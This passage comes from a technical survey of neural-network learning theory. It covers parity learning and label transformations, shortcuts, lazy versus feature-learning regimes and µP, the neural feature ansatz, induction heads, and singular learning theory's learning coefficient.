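With a squared-error loss and fresh examples, gradient descent cannot do this, because the label appears in its gradient only as y itself. One way to avoid this restriction is to change the loss. With the absolute error |y − f|, where f is the network's output, the first gradient depends on the sign of y, and the average of sign(y) × z is about −0.44.

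Reusing data has a similar effect, as Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. After one step, the weights contain a small multiple of each example, proportional to its label. When the same example returns, w · x includes a term proportional to y, so the second gradient depends on higher powers of y. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch found the direction for the cubic target above. With fresh batches, the network learned nothing about that direction. This disproved a conjecture in the 2023 leap paper about how much reuse could help. Even with reuse, the network did not quickly learn a fourth-degree target that is the same for z and −z, because no transformation of its label correlates with z.

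*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It proves that efficient statistical-query algorithms need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is above 2, and gives an algorithm that needs only about that many. According to *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024), a suitable transformation reduces the leap of any polynomial that depends on only a few directions to at most 2, so about d examples are enough. Some functions remain hard even with such transformations. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the example of z²exp(−z²), which has a generative exponent of 4 and so requires about d² examples, or a million when d = 1,000.

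Transforming the label doesn't make a plain parity easier to learn. If y is always +1 or −1, every function of y has the form αy + β, so the leap stays at 3. Extra information about the intermediate steps does help. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one of three relevant bits leaves a parity of two, which reduces the number of examples needed from about d² to about d. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) cites proofs that a one-layer transformer can learn long parities efficiently if it is also trained to predict the intermediate parities. The intermediate parities turn the task into something like a staircase.

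So anyone who claims that training will not find a feature has to specify the loss, the learning rule, the starting weights, whether examples are repeated, and what else the data contain.

### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

Networks tend to learn simple features first, and sometimes learn only those. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. A simple feature is a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about.

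A shortcut can delay the learning of a harder feature, such as a parity. Let y = x₁x₂x₃, and suppose that x₄ equals y on 90% of examples. The average of yx₄ is then 0.8, so the network finds x₄ after about a thousand examples and is right 90% of the time. Its output is now 0.8x₄, and the remaining error is y − 0.8x₄. This reduces the signal for the parity to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its former size and the noise to 0.6 of its former size. The network therefore needs about 2.8 times as many examples to find the parity, or 2.8 million instead of one million. If x₄ equals y on 99% of examples, it needs about 25 times as many. If the two always agree, no error remains and the network never learns the parity.

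Whether a feature counts as simple depends on the training rule as well as the data, as the comparison of Muon with plain gradient descent showed.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to say whether a path joined two points in a random graph with 24 points and 24 connections. After about 2,000 training steps, it was right more than 80% of the time. Further tests suggested that it mostly used a shortcut, relying on how many connections each of the two points had, since well-connected points are more likely to be joined.

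They then designed a task without this shortcut. The graph is either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points, and the model must determine whether two given points are on the same ring. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so a model that uses fewer than n of them can do no better than chance. The amount of training GPT-2-style models needed grew roughly exponentially with n. A model with 10 million weights failed at n = 7, a graph of only 14 points, after 100,000 training steps with 512 new graphs per step.

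### Transformers and language models

The ring task comes closest to showing that there are tasks transformers, the architecture of language models, can't learn by gradient descent. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of each token, gives usable information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if this number stays constant as the input grows. They prove, under technical assumptions, that gradient descent fails on a version of the ring task with one or three rings. The obstacle is training, since a transformer whose depth grows slowly with n could represent the solution.

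In theory, letting the model write intermediate steps did not remove the barrier unless it was also trained on what those steps should be. Transformers trained this way learned tasks of this kind efficiently.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, prove an upper limit on a transformer's error on new inputs. The limit rises as the products in the target get longer, consistent with earlier experiments where transformers favoured short products. But the limit applies to an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights and a flat loss around them, and an upper limit on error cannot show that training fails.

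All these results concern synthetic tasks, so none of them shows that a language model trained on ordinary text lacks a particular feature it could represent. Extending them is difficult because the leap is defined for independent inputs and a known target, whereas words in a text depend on one another and nobody can write down the target as a sum of products. The dependence between words may also supply the lower steps that a parity lacks. For example, the word "forecast" alone makes "Celsius" more likely after "degrees", so the weather neuron is closer to the first step of a staircase than to a parity. To prove that training will not produce some other feature, a theorist would have to show that no simpler pattern in the text leads to it.

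## Very wide networks and the gradient outer product: when features change, and in which directions

A neural network can fit its training data while its hidden features hardly change. It then behaves like the fixed-feature methods of the previous section, which need far more examples for targets such as parities. Whether this happens depends on how the developer scales the weights, the output and the learning rate with the network's width (the number of neurons in each hidden layer).

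### The linearised network

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output and θ₀ its starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of x. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features, and training only decides how much of each to use.

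With the loss ½(f − y)², one step of gradient descent on an example x′ with target y′ moves the weights by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′; θ₀). The output on any other input x therefore changes by

−η K(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much correcting the network on one input changes its output on another. If K is large for two weather reports but small for a weather report and a geometry lesson, correcting the network on one report also corrects it on the other and has little effect on the lesson. K does not change during training, so the whole run reduces to a linear regression problem that theorists can solve. Theorists can also predict the linearised network's error on new inputs quite accurately, as Simon and colleagues describe.

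### Why features stay fixed in one limit and move in another

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show with a small network when the approximation becomes exact. The network has one input number, n hidden neurons, and random starting weights u and v of size about 1:

f(x) = c (v₁σ(u₁x) + v₂σ(u₂x) + … + vₙσ(uₙx))

One gradient step moves each u by about ηc. Everything depends on how c and η change with n. For n = 10,000, the approximate sizes are:

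| | c = 1/√n, η = 1 | c = 1/n, η = n |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in one neuron's activation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Effect of that change on the output | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Effect of all 10,000 changes together | 1 | 1 |

The small effects add up because gradient descent moves every neuron in a direction that reduces the loss. Before training, by contrast, the neurons' contributions to the output have random signs and mostly cancel.

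With the first scaling, each activation changes less during training the wider the network is, but the output still changes enough for the network to learn. At infinite width, the hidden features stay exactly as the random starting weights set them, and K stays fixed. This is the extreme case of lazy training. A network in this limit would have no weather neuron unless its starting weights happened to produce one. With the second scaling, called mean-field, the activations change by a fixed amount however wide the network is, and training is rich.

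Yang and Hu studied a broad family of scalings for fully connected networks. They proved that if training neither blows up nor stalls as the width grows, either the last hidden layer's features change or the network follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to Adam and similar optimisers, which developers use for language models.

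Pretraining is useless in the kernel limit because the network's features stay as they were at random initialization. Yang and Hu illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In networks that learn features, the vectors for cities separated from those for states, and the separation became clearer as width increased.

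### Output scale

A network can train lazily without being very wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number α.

A model with a single weight w is enough to see why. Let its output be α(w² − 1), start at w = 1, and set the target to 1. With α = 30, training ends at w = 1.0165, and the linearised model ends at 1.0167. The weight barely moved, because a tiny movement was enough. With α = 0.1, training ends at w = 3.32 and the linearised model at 6, so the approximation fails badly. Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy if

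(distance to the target) × (curvature of the output in the weights) / (slope of the output in the weights)²

is much smaller than 1. Here the quantity equals 1/(2α), which is 0.017 in the first case and 5 in the second.

Their main illustration uses a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons, which labels the data, and a larger "student" network that learns from the labels. Simon and colleagues reproduced it with 200 student neurons and two-dimensional inputs. At an output scale of 0.1, the student's neurons grew and turned until they clustered around the teacher's three directions. At a scale of 30, the loss still fell, but the neurons hardly moved, so individually they showed no trace of the three directions.

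Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights instead, which has a similar effect. With 100-dimensional inputs, the student's error on new data rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the linearised model's error. They also trained wide image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A VGG-11 network got 89.7% of test images right with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training, while a ResNet got 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap reflects slow optimisation, since the lazy networks also got only 55 to 61% of their training images right. In other work, a specially designed linearised network reached 77.4%. Still, image classifiers that perform well are evidently far from the lazy limit.

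The kernel theory may describe later stages of training better. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear in the weights. If so, fine-tuning mostly reuses features formed during pretraining.

### Maximal update parameterisation

Yang and Hu also asked which scaling lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging, and called the answer the maximal update parameterisation, or µP. Compared with common practice, µP starts the output weights smaller and sets the learning rate by a different rule for each type of layer. With Adam, the learning rate of hidden layers is proportional to 1/width, so a network 64 times as wide uses 1/64 of the learning rate in those layers.

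µP lets a developer find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, which is the main practical success of the theory of wide networks. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for an ordinary image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. With µP, the best setting for width 128 was also the best for width 8,192. The researchers then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining it. Several developers of open language models have since used variants of µP.

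Theorists can prove only in simple cases that the best learning rate transfers across widths. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) covers linear networks. With one training example of standard size and L trained layers, the output of a wide network after the first step is approximately ηLy, where η is the learning rate and y is the target. The best learning rate for that step is therefore about 1/L for any wide network. Hayou also proves that, for any fixed number of steps, the best rate converges to a non-zero constant as the width grows.

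The usual explanation for why µP lets learning rates transfer across widths may not be right for language models. µP assumes that a weight update lines up with a layer's inputs better than the weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while training LLaMA models. It soon fell to about 1 at every width, so the assumption held only briefly. For the rest of training, a form of weight decay that does not shrink with the learning rate kept the changes in activations similar across widths. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mostly acts like a gentler start to training, and they were able to largely replace µP with a gentler start. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites findings that µP's benefit comes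 mainly early in training. Transfer between networks of different depth is less settled, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026).

Even a complete theory of µP would not predict which features form. µP's rules set how far activations move but not in which direction. They don't depend on the data, so they are the same for a model trained on weather reports and one trained on Python code. The infinite-width limit does determine the features for a given dataset, but to compute it for Word2Vec, Yang and Hu had to work through the training run.

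### A formula for the directions

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula that does name directions. It relates the first layer's weights W to the trained network's gradient with respect to its input x (not its weights):

WᵀW ∝ average over the data of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

They call it the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). The left side is the Gram matrix of the first layer. Its diagonal entries give the total squared weight on each input, and the other entries show which inputs the neurons combine. The right side is the average gradient outer product, whose diagonal entries give the average squared sensitivity of the output to each input. According to the formula, then, the first layer gives most weight to the directions in which small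 changes affect the output most.

Take f(x) = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). The first two diagonal entries of the outer product are x₂² and x₁², which average 1, and the entry that links the two inputs is x₁x₂, which averages 0. With four inputs, the matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
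| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the first layer should put equal weight on x₁ and x₂ and none on the rest. We can check this with a network of two squaring neurons, because

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The neurons' input weights are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), and their Gram matrix is exactly twice the matrix above.

The same example shows that the formula identifies the part of the input that matters, but not how the neurons divide it up or what the network computes from it. A pair of neurons, one responding only to x₁ and the other only to x₂, would give the same Gram matrix. The function ½(x₁² + x₂²) has the same gradient outer product as x₁x₂.

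Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the formula on networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. They applied it at each layer, using gradients with respect to that layer's input. The median correlation between the formula's two sides was above 0.85. For four tasks using photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. Unexpectedly, in a network trained to detect lipstick, both matrices gave most weight to the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by less than 4%, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27%.

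The formula often fits better when the gradient outer product is raised to some power. Deep linear networks show why. In the canary and salmon example, the network's overall matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, so its gradient outer product has eigenvalues of 9 and 1. If the network has two balanced layers, each layer has singular values of √3 and 1, so the first layer's Gram matrix has eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the square roots of 9 and 1. With L balanced layers, the power is 1/L. For nonlinear networks, researchers usually choose the power by experiment, and often use ½.

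### Recursive feature machines

The right side of the formula depends on the trained network, so on its own the formula predicts nothing before training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned it into a procedure that needs only the data, the recursive feature machine. It uses a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar examples, and measures the distance between inputs x and z by

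√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))

At first M is the identity matrix, so every input counts equally. The procedure fits the kernel method, computes the average gradient outer product of the fitted function, uses that as the new M, and repeats. If the target is x₁x₂, the first fit should be more sensitive to x₁ and x₂ than to the other inputs. The new M then gives more weight to differences in x₁ and x₂, which improves the next fit.

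The results are good evidence that the formula is at least partly right. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the main direction that the procedure found had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction in the first layer of a trained network. On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines reached an average accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 79.4% for neural networks and 83.8% for the same kernel method with M left fixed, so learning features added a modest 1.6 percentage points.

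*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that recursive feature machines also grok modular arithmetic, although they have no neurons and use no gradient descent on weights. The matrices they learn consist of blocks in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Such matrices are simplest to describe in terms of waves, which fits the earlier account of modular addition. Recursive feature machines do not fully match neural networks, however, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version to narrow the gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

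*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies the procedure to the activations of language models. Researchers can use the main directions of the learned matrix to detect a concept or to steer the model towards it. The method can find several relevant directions at once, even if the concept depends on them nonlinearly. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs examples of the concept. The gradients come from the kernel method that researchers fit to the activations, not from the language model, so here too a direction may describe the activations without being one that the model uses.

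### Why the formula usually holds, and when it fails

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the formula only in special cases. The simplest has one training example x and first-layer weights that start at zero. Every update to a neuron's weights is then a multiple of x, as is the gradient of the output. Both sides of the formula are therefore multiples of xxᵀ. Large random starting weights break this match because they add a part unrelated to the data.

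Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a related formula that must hold exactly once training with weight decay has converged. Let h be a layer's input, W its weights, λ the strength of weight decay and ℓ the loss on one example. At convergence, the pull of weight decay on W balances the gradient of the loss. Multiplying this balance by Wᵀ gives

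WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ℓ)hᵀ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The linear network with one weight per layer provides a check. With a target strength of 3 and weight decay of 1.5, it ends with an output strength of 1.5 and a remaining error of 1.5. The formula gives 1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.5 for the squared first-layer weight, which agrees with the earlier solution.

For a common class of kernel methods, this formula and the ansatz are weighted sums of the same terms, with slightly different weights. In an experiment on addition modulo 61, the two sets of weights were almost exactly proportional. That explains why the ansatz usually works, though the argument does not directly cover deep networks.

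Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the input is almost always (1, 1, 0, 0). In about one input in 100,000, each entry is instead drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. On the usual input, the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so the outer product mostly reflects those two variables. But the network must also compute x₃x₄ on the rare inputs, and the coefficient of that term is 50 times larger, so most of the first layer's weight goes to x₃ and x₄. In a trained network, the cosine similarity between the Gram matrix and the outer product was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula.

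The example is artificial, but language also contains rare patterns with large effects. A direction that matters only in geometry lessons could count for little in an average over all text, even if the network has substantial weights for it. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in a language model.

The exact formula holds only with weight decay, and in experiments on images it matched the weights poorly until late in training. It also holds at every point where training could stop, so it cannot determine which of those points training will reach.

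In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, based on noise. Random variation between training batches spreads a layer's activations out, while weight decay shrinks them. When the two effects balance, the layer's activations, gradients and weights should align with one another. This gives six relations per layer, three for its input side and three for its output side. One is a variant of the ansatz that uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output.

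Their proof assumes that training has settled and that activations and gradients have similar overall sizes on every example. In practice the noise rarely dies out completely, and some of the relations break. When they do, Ziyin and colleagues predict that powers of the matrices align instead. Nearly all the positive powers they measured lay between 1/3 and 3, as predicted. The theory is harder to refute because it allows dozens of combinations of relations, and a researcher has to measure a trained layer to find out which applies. Different layers of one network often show different combinations.

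### How layers share the work

The ansatz describes each layer separately, but not how much each one contributes. In a trained classifier, examples of the same class move closer together from layer to layer until they cluster tightly around their average in the last hidden layer, an end state called neural collapse. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) links this collapse to the outer product, using a version of the recursive feature machine that applies a new matrix at every layer. Simon and colleagues note that the improvement from layer to layer is often regular. In large language models, each layer reduces one measure of next-token prediction error by about the same factor.

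The spring-block theory explains such patterns by comparing the network to a row of blocks on a rough surface, joined by springs and pulled from the output end. Each spring is a layer, and its stretch represents how much that layer helps to separate the classes. Friction represents the network's nonlinearity, and shaking represents noise in training. Suppose the pull is 10 and friction takes up 2 at each of three blocks. The springs behind the blocks then carry forces of 8, 6 and 4, so the layers nearest the output contribute most to separating the classes. Shaking helps the blocks slip, which spreads the force more evenly across the springs.

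The theory reproduces an experimental diagram that shows whether shallow or deep layers learn more at different levels of noise and nonlinearity. It also connects how learning is distributed across layers to how well the network generalises. Since the model's variables are whole layers, it could suggest whether a feature for temperatures is likely to form early or late in the network, but only if someone already knew that such a feature would form. Nobody has shown from the equations of gradient descent that nonlinearity must act like friction, as the analogy assumes.

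## Induction heads and singular learning theory: dating the appearance of a circuit

The theory of wide networks predicts how far features move, and the gradient outer product gives their directions, but neither predicts when a circuit will form in a language model. The induction head is the circuit whose timing researchers know best. It is a small attention circuit that appears early in training in language models of very different sizes. Some theorists have derived it from gradient descent in simplified transformers. Others use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, to look for points in training when a network's structure changes.

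### How the circuit works

An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, the head makes B more likely to come next. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the position before it and copies that token into the residual stream as a mark. In the sequence "A B C A", for example, B carries the mark A. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, A, with all the marks. It attends to the position marked A and copies the token there, B, which raises B's probability.

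Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat the comparison as a lookup in a memory. If x is the vector of the current token and m the mark at an earlier position, the score of that position is

xᵀWm

where W is a sum of terms, one for each token, that pair the token's vector with the vector of its mark. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. With 128 entries, a matching pair scores about 1, and any other pair typically scores about 0.09 in size.

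The rule works for any A and B, even if the model never saw them together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by how it behaves on a random sequence of tokens repeated twice. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely.

### A sudden appearance

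Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot pass information from one attention layer to another, showed none of these changes.

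The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when it was repeated. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Two interventions strengthen the case. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each attention head could match on a mixture of a token and its predecessor, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and some training runs had only 15 saved copies of the model. Olsson and colleagues also noted that models might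 learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

### Repetition and few-shot learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more specifically to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that this ability depends mainly on function vector heads rather than induction heads. Function vector heads carry a vector that represents the task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers can get the model to do the task on a prompt without examples by adding this vector to the model's activations.

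The two kinds of head are easy to confuse, because function vector heads also tend to score fairly high as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads hurt it considerably. But removing induction heads had the larger effect on the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, in most of the models.

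Some function vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction, so induction might still be a necessary stage. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained models with a billion weights and left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, which was 31.7% of tokens. These models were 66% less accurate than normally trained ones at repeating random sequences, and the sudden change in the loss difference disappeared. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random did not affect copying.

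Few-shot learning nevertheless emerged in the new model at about the same time as in normal models. On 34 tasks that required producing an answer rather than copying it, the new model averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question being tested, the new model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. The experiment shows that few-shot learning does not require the sudden transition, but not that it can do without induction heads, because the new model still had some weak ones.

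The 2022 evidence still supports the narrower claim that induction heads form suddenly and make models much better at predicting repeated text. It also shows how researchers can credit a circuit with an ability that merely develops alongside it, even when they know precisely when the circuit formed.

### Deriving the circuit from gradient descent

Bietti and colleagues derived the order in which the parts of the circuit form. They generated sequences of 256 characters in which most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. But a few trigger characters were each always followed by the same character within a sequence, and that character was chosen again for every new sequence. A model can learn the Shakespeare pairs during training, but it has to read the trigger pairs from the sequence itself.

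Their simplified transformer had two attention layers with one head each. They froze the token vectors and several matrices at random values, and trained only the weights that match tokens, copy the result to the output and store the general letter pairs. They proved that three gradient steps can build the circuit, in this order:

1. The output weights learn to copy. At the start the attention is spread evenly over the text, so the model sees an average of all earlier characters. After a repeated trigger, the right answer is certain to be among them, while other characters appear no more often than usual. This is enough for the gradient to link each character with itself.
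2. The induction head learns where to look. Now that copying works, attending more to the right answer lowers the loss, so the gradient strengthens the match between a trigger and its mark.
3. The previous-token head learns to attend to the position just before, which sharpens the marks.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and training that updates one matrix at a time, whereas ordinary training updates them all together. Its main prediction still held in experiments with ordinary training steps on the simplified model. When the researchers froze the output weights for the first 300 steps, the attention weights learned nothing until the output weights had started to learn. When everything was trained together, the model learned the general letter pairs before it had fully learned to use the triggers.

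Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied a different task, in which a transformer with two attention layers classifies an item using labelled examples in the prompt. An induction head emerged suddenly here too. Reddy attributes this to a chain of operations that the network learns one after another, with the loss improving little until the chain is complete.

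*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves, for a simplified two-layer transformer, that the training data can lead a head to attend to the previous token. The training sequences come from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and every sequence has its own table of probabilities. The gradient of the first attention layer measures how much information the symbol at one position gives about the symbol at another. Among earlier symbols, the previous one gives the most information about the current one, so the head learns to attend to it.

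In a two-symbol chain that repeats the last symbol 90% of the time, the correlation between symbols is 0.8 for neighbours, 0.64 at a distance of two and 0.51 at a distance of three. The relevant measure of information is the square of the correlation, which is 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26 at these distances. The gradient is therefore largest for the previous position, and the head learns to attend there. A chain that switches symbols 90% of the time has the same squared correlations, so the two kinds of sequence reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

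If this explanation is right, the first layer should learn to attend to a different earlier position when each symbol depends on that position. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on several such patterns, and the first layer's weights converged to the pattern in the data. Their proof requires the sequence length to be much larger than the number of distinct symbols, whereas Bietti and colleagues assumed the reverse. Language models often don't meet Nichani and colleagues' requirement, because their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and many training texts are shorter than that.

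### Predicting when and whether it forms

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) predicts how long an induction head takes to emerge in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. The paper proves that the model's weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of the space of all weights. In experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length should quadruple the time.

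Models trained on ordinary text behave differently. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (texts per update) and the context size C (tokens per text) and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear:

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts that the induction head appears after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 820 million tokens but only 390 updates. A longer context thus makes the induction head appear after fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic task. Their explanation, which could also apply here, is that longer contexts in ordinary text supply more tokens per update and more repeated pairs,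 which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right pair.

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This makes the formula look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the token count is by definition the number of updates multiplied by B and C. Still, a developer can use the formula before training starts. It was fitted to earlier runs rather than derived from gradient descent, so it does not explain the exponents.

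Aoyama and colleagues also found conditions under which the circuit does not form. No induction heads appeared in models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer. In a further experiment, they generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English and controlled two quantities. Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the text, and reliability, r, is how often the same continuation then follows. For a two-layer model, the boundary between forming and not forming was approximately

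r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the old continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. Few results on language-like data predict the absence of a circuit this explicitly. Repetition alone was not enough. When the next token depended on the current one only through the imposed repeats, no induction heads formed by the main measure, even with f and r both at 0.9.

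The transition can occur without anything unusual in the data at that point in training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training samples that contributed most to induction heads and found that these samples were spread evenly over the training run. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window where induction heads normally emerge. As with parities, a sudden change in a score can follow a long period of steady progress.

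### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

All these studies began with a known circuit. Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms over the course of training, also looks for changes that nobody has described yet. Its main tool comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which the data do not fully determine the weights.

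Neural networks are models of this kind. In the linear network ŷ = bax, only the product ba matters, so the best weights form a curve rather than a single point. A minimum is degenerate if the loss stays the same or rises unusually slowly when the weights change in some direction.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. Take all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks,

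V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Three small cases show how λ behaves:

| Loss near the minimum | Weights with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | an interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | an interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| (u + v)² | a strip of width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

The last network has two weights but the same λ as the first, because changing u and v by opposite amounts has no effect. If the data fix all d weights in the ordinary way, λ is d/2, and every direction in which the weights can change freely lowers it. One can therefore read λ as a measure of a solution's complexity that counts only what the data constrain.

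### Free energy and sudden transitions

A Bayesian learner does not choose one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability, which after n samples is proportional to e^(−nL) times a prior probability, where L is the average loss. A region around a minimum gets a total probability of roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of weights that do almost equally well, meaning within about 1/n of the minimum. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the total is the free energy:

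F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The learner favours the region with the lowest F. When two solutions have equal losses, it therefore prefers the simpler one, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. When the losses differ, the preference depends on n. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.52 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 40:

| Samples n | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
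|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 589 | 776 |
| 10,000 | 5,292 | 5,368 |
| 14,400 | 7,584 | 7,583 |
| 20,000 | 10,499 | 10,396 |

The complex solution becomes more probable when 0.02n exceeds 30 ln n, at about 14,400 samples. The change is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on F. At 14,800 samples, the complex solution is already more than 2,000 times as probable as the simple one. The formula omits smaller terms that could move the threshold somewhat.

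This is an attractive explanation for sudden changes, but it does not by itself predict one, because calculating the threshold requires the loss and λ of a solution the network has not yet found.

### Stages in small transformers

Finding λ exactly is hard. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), it generally takes mathematics specific to the model. Researchers therefore estimate it by sampling. A program starts from the trained weights w* and takes many small, noisy gradient steps, while an added penalty pulls it back towards w*. The estimate is

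λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

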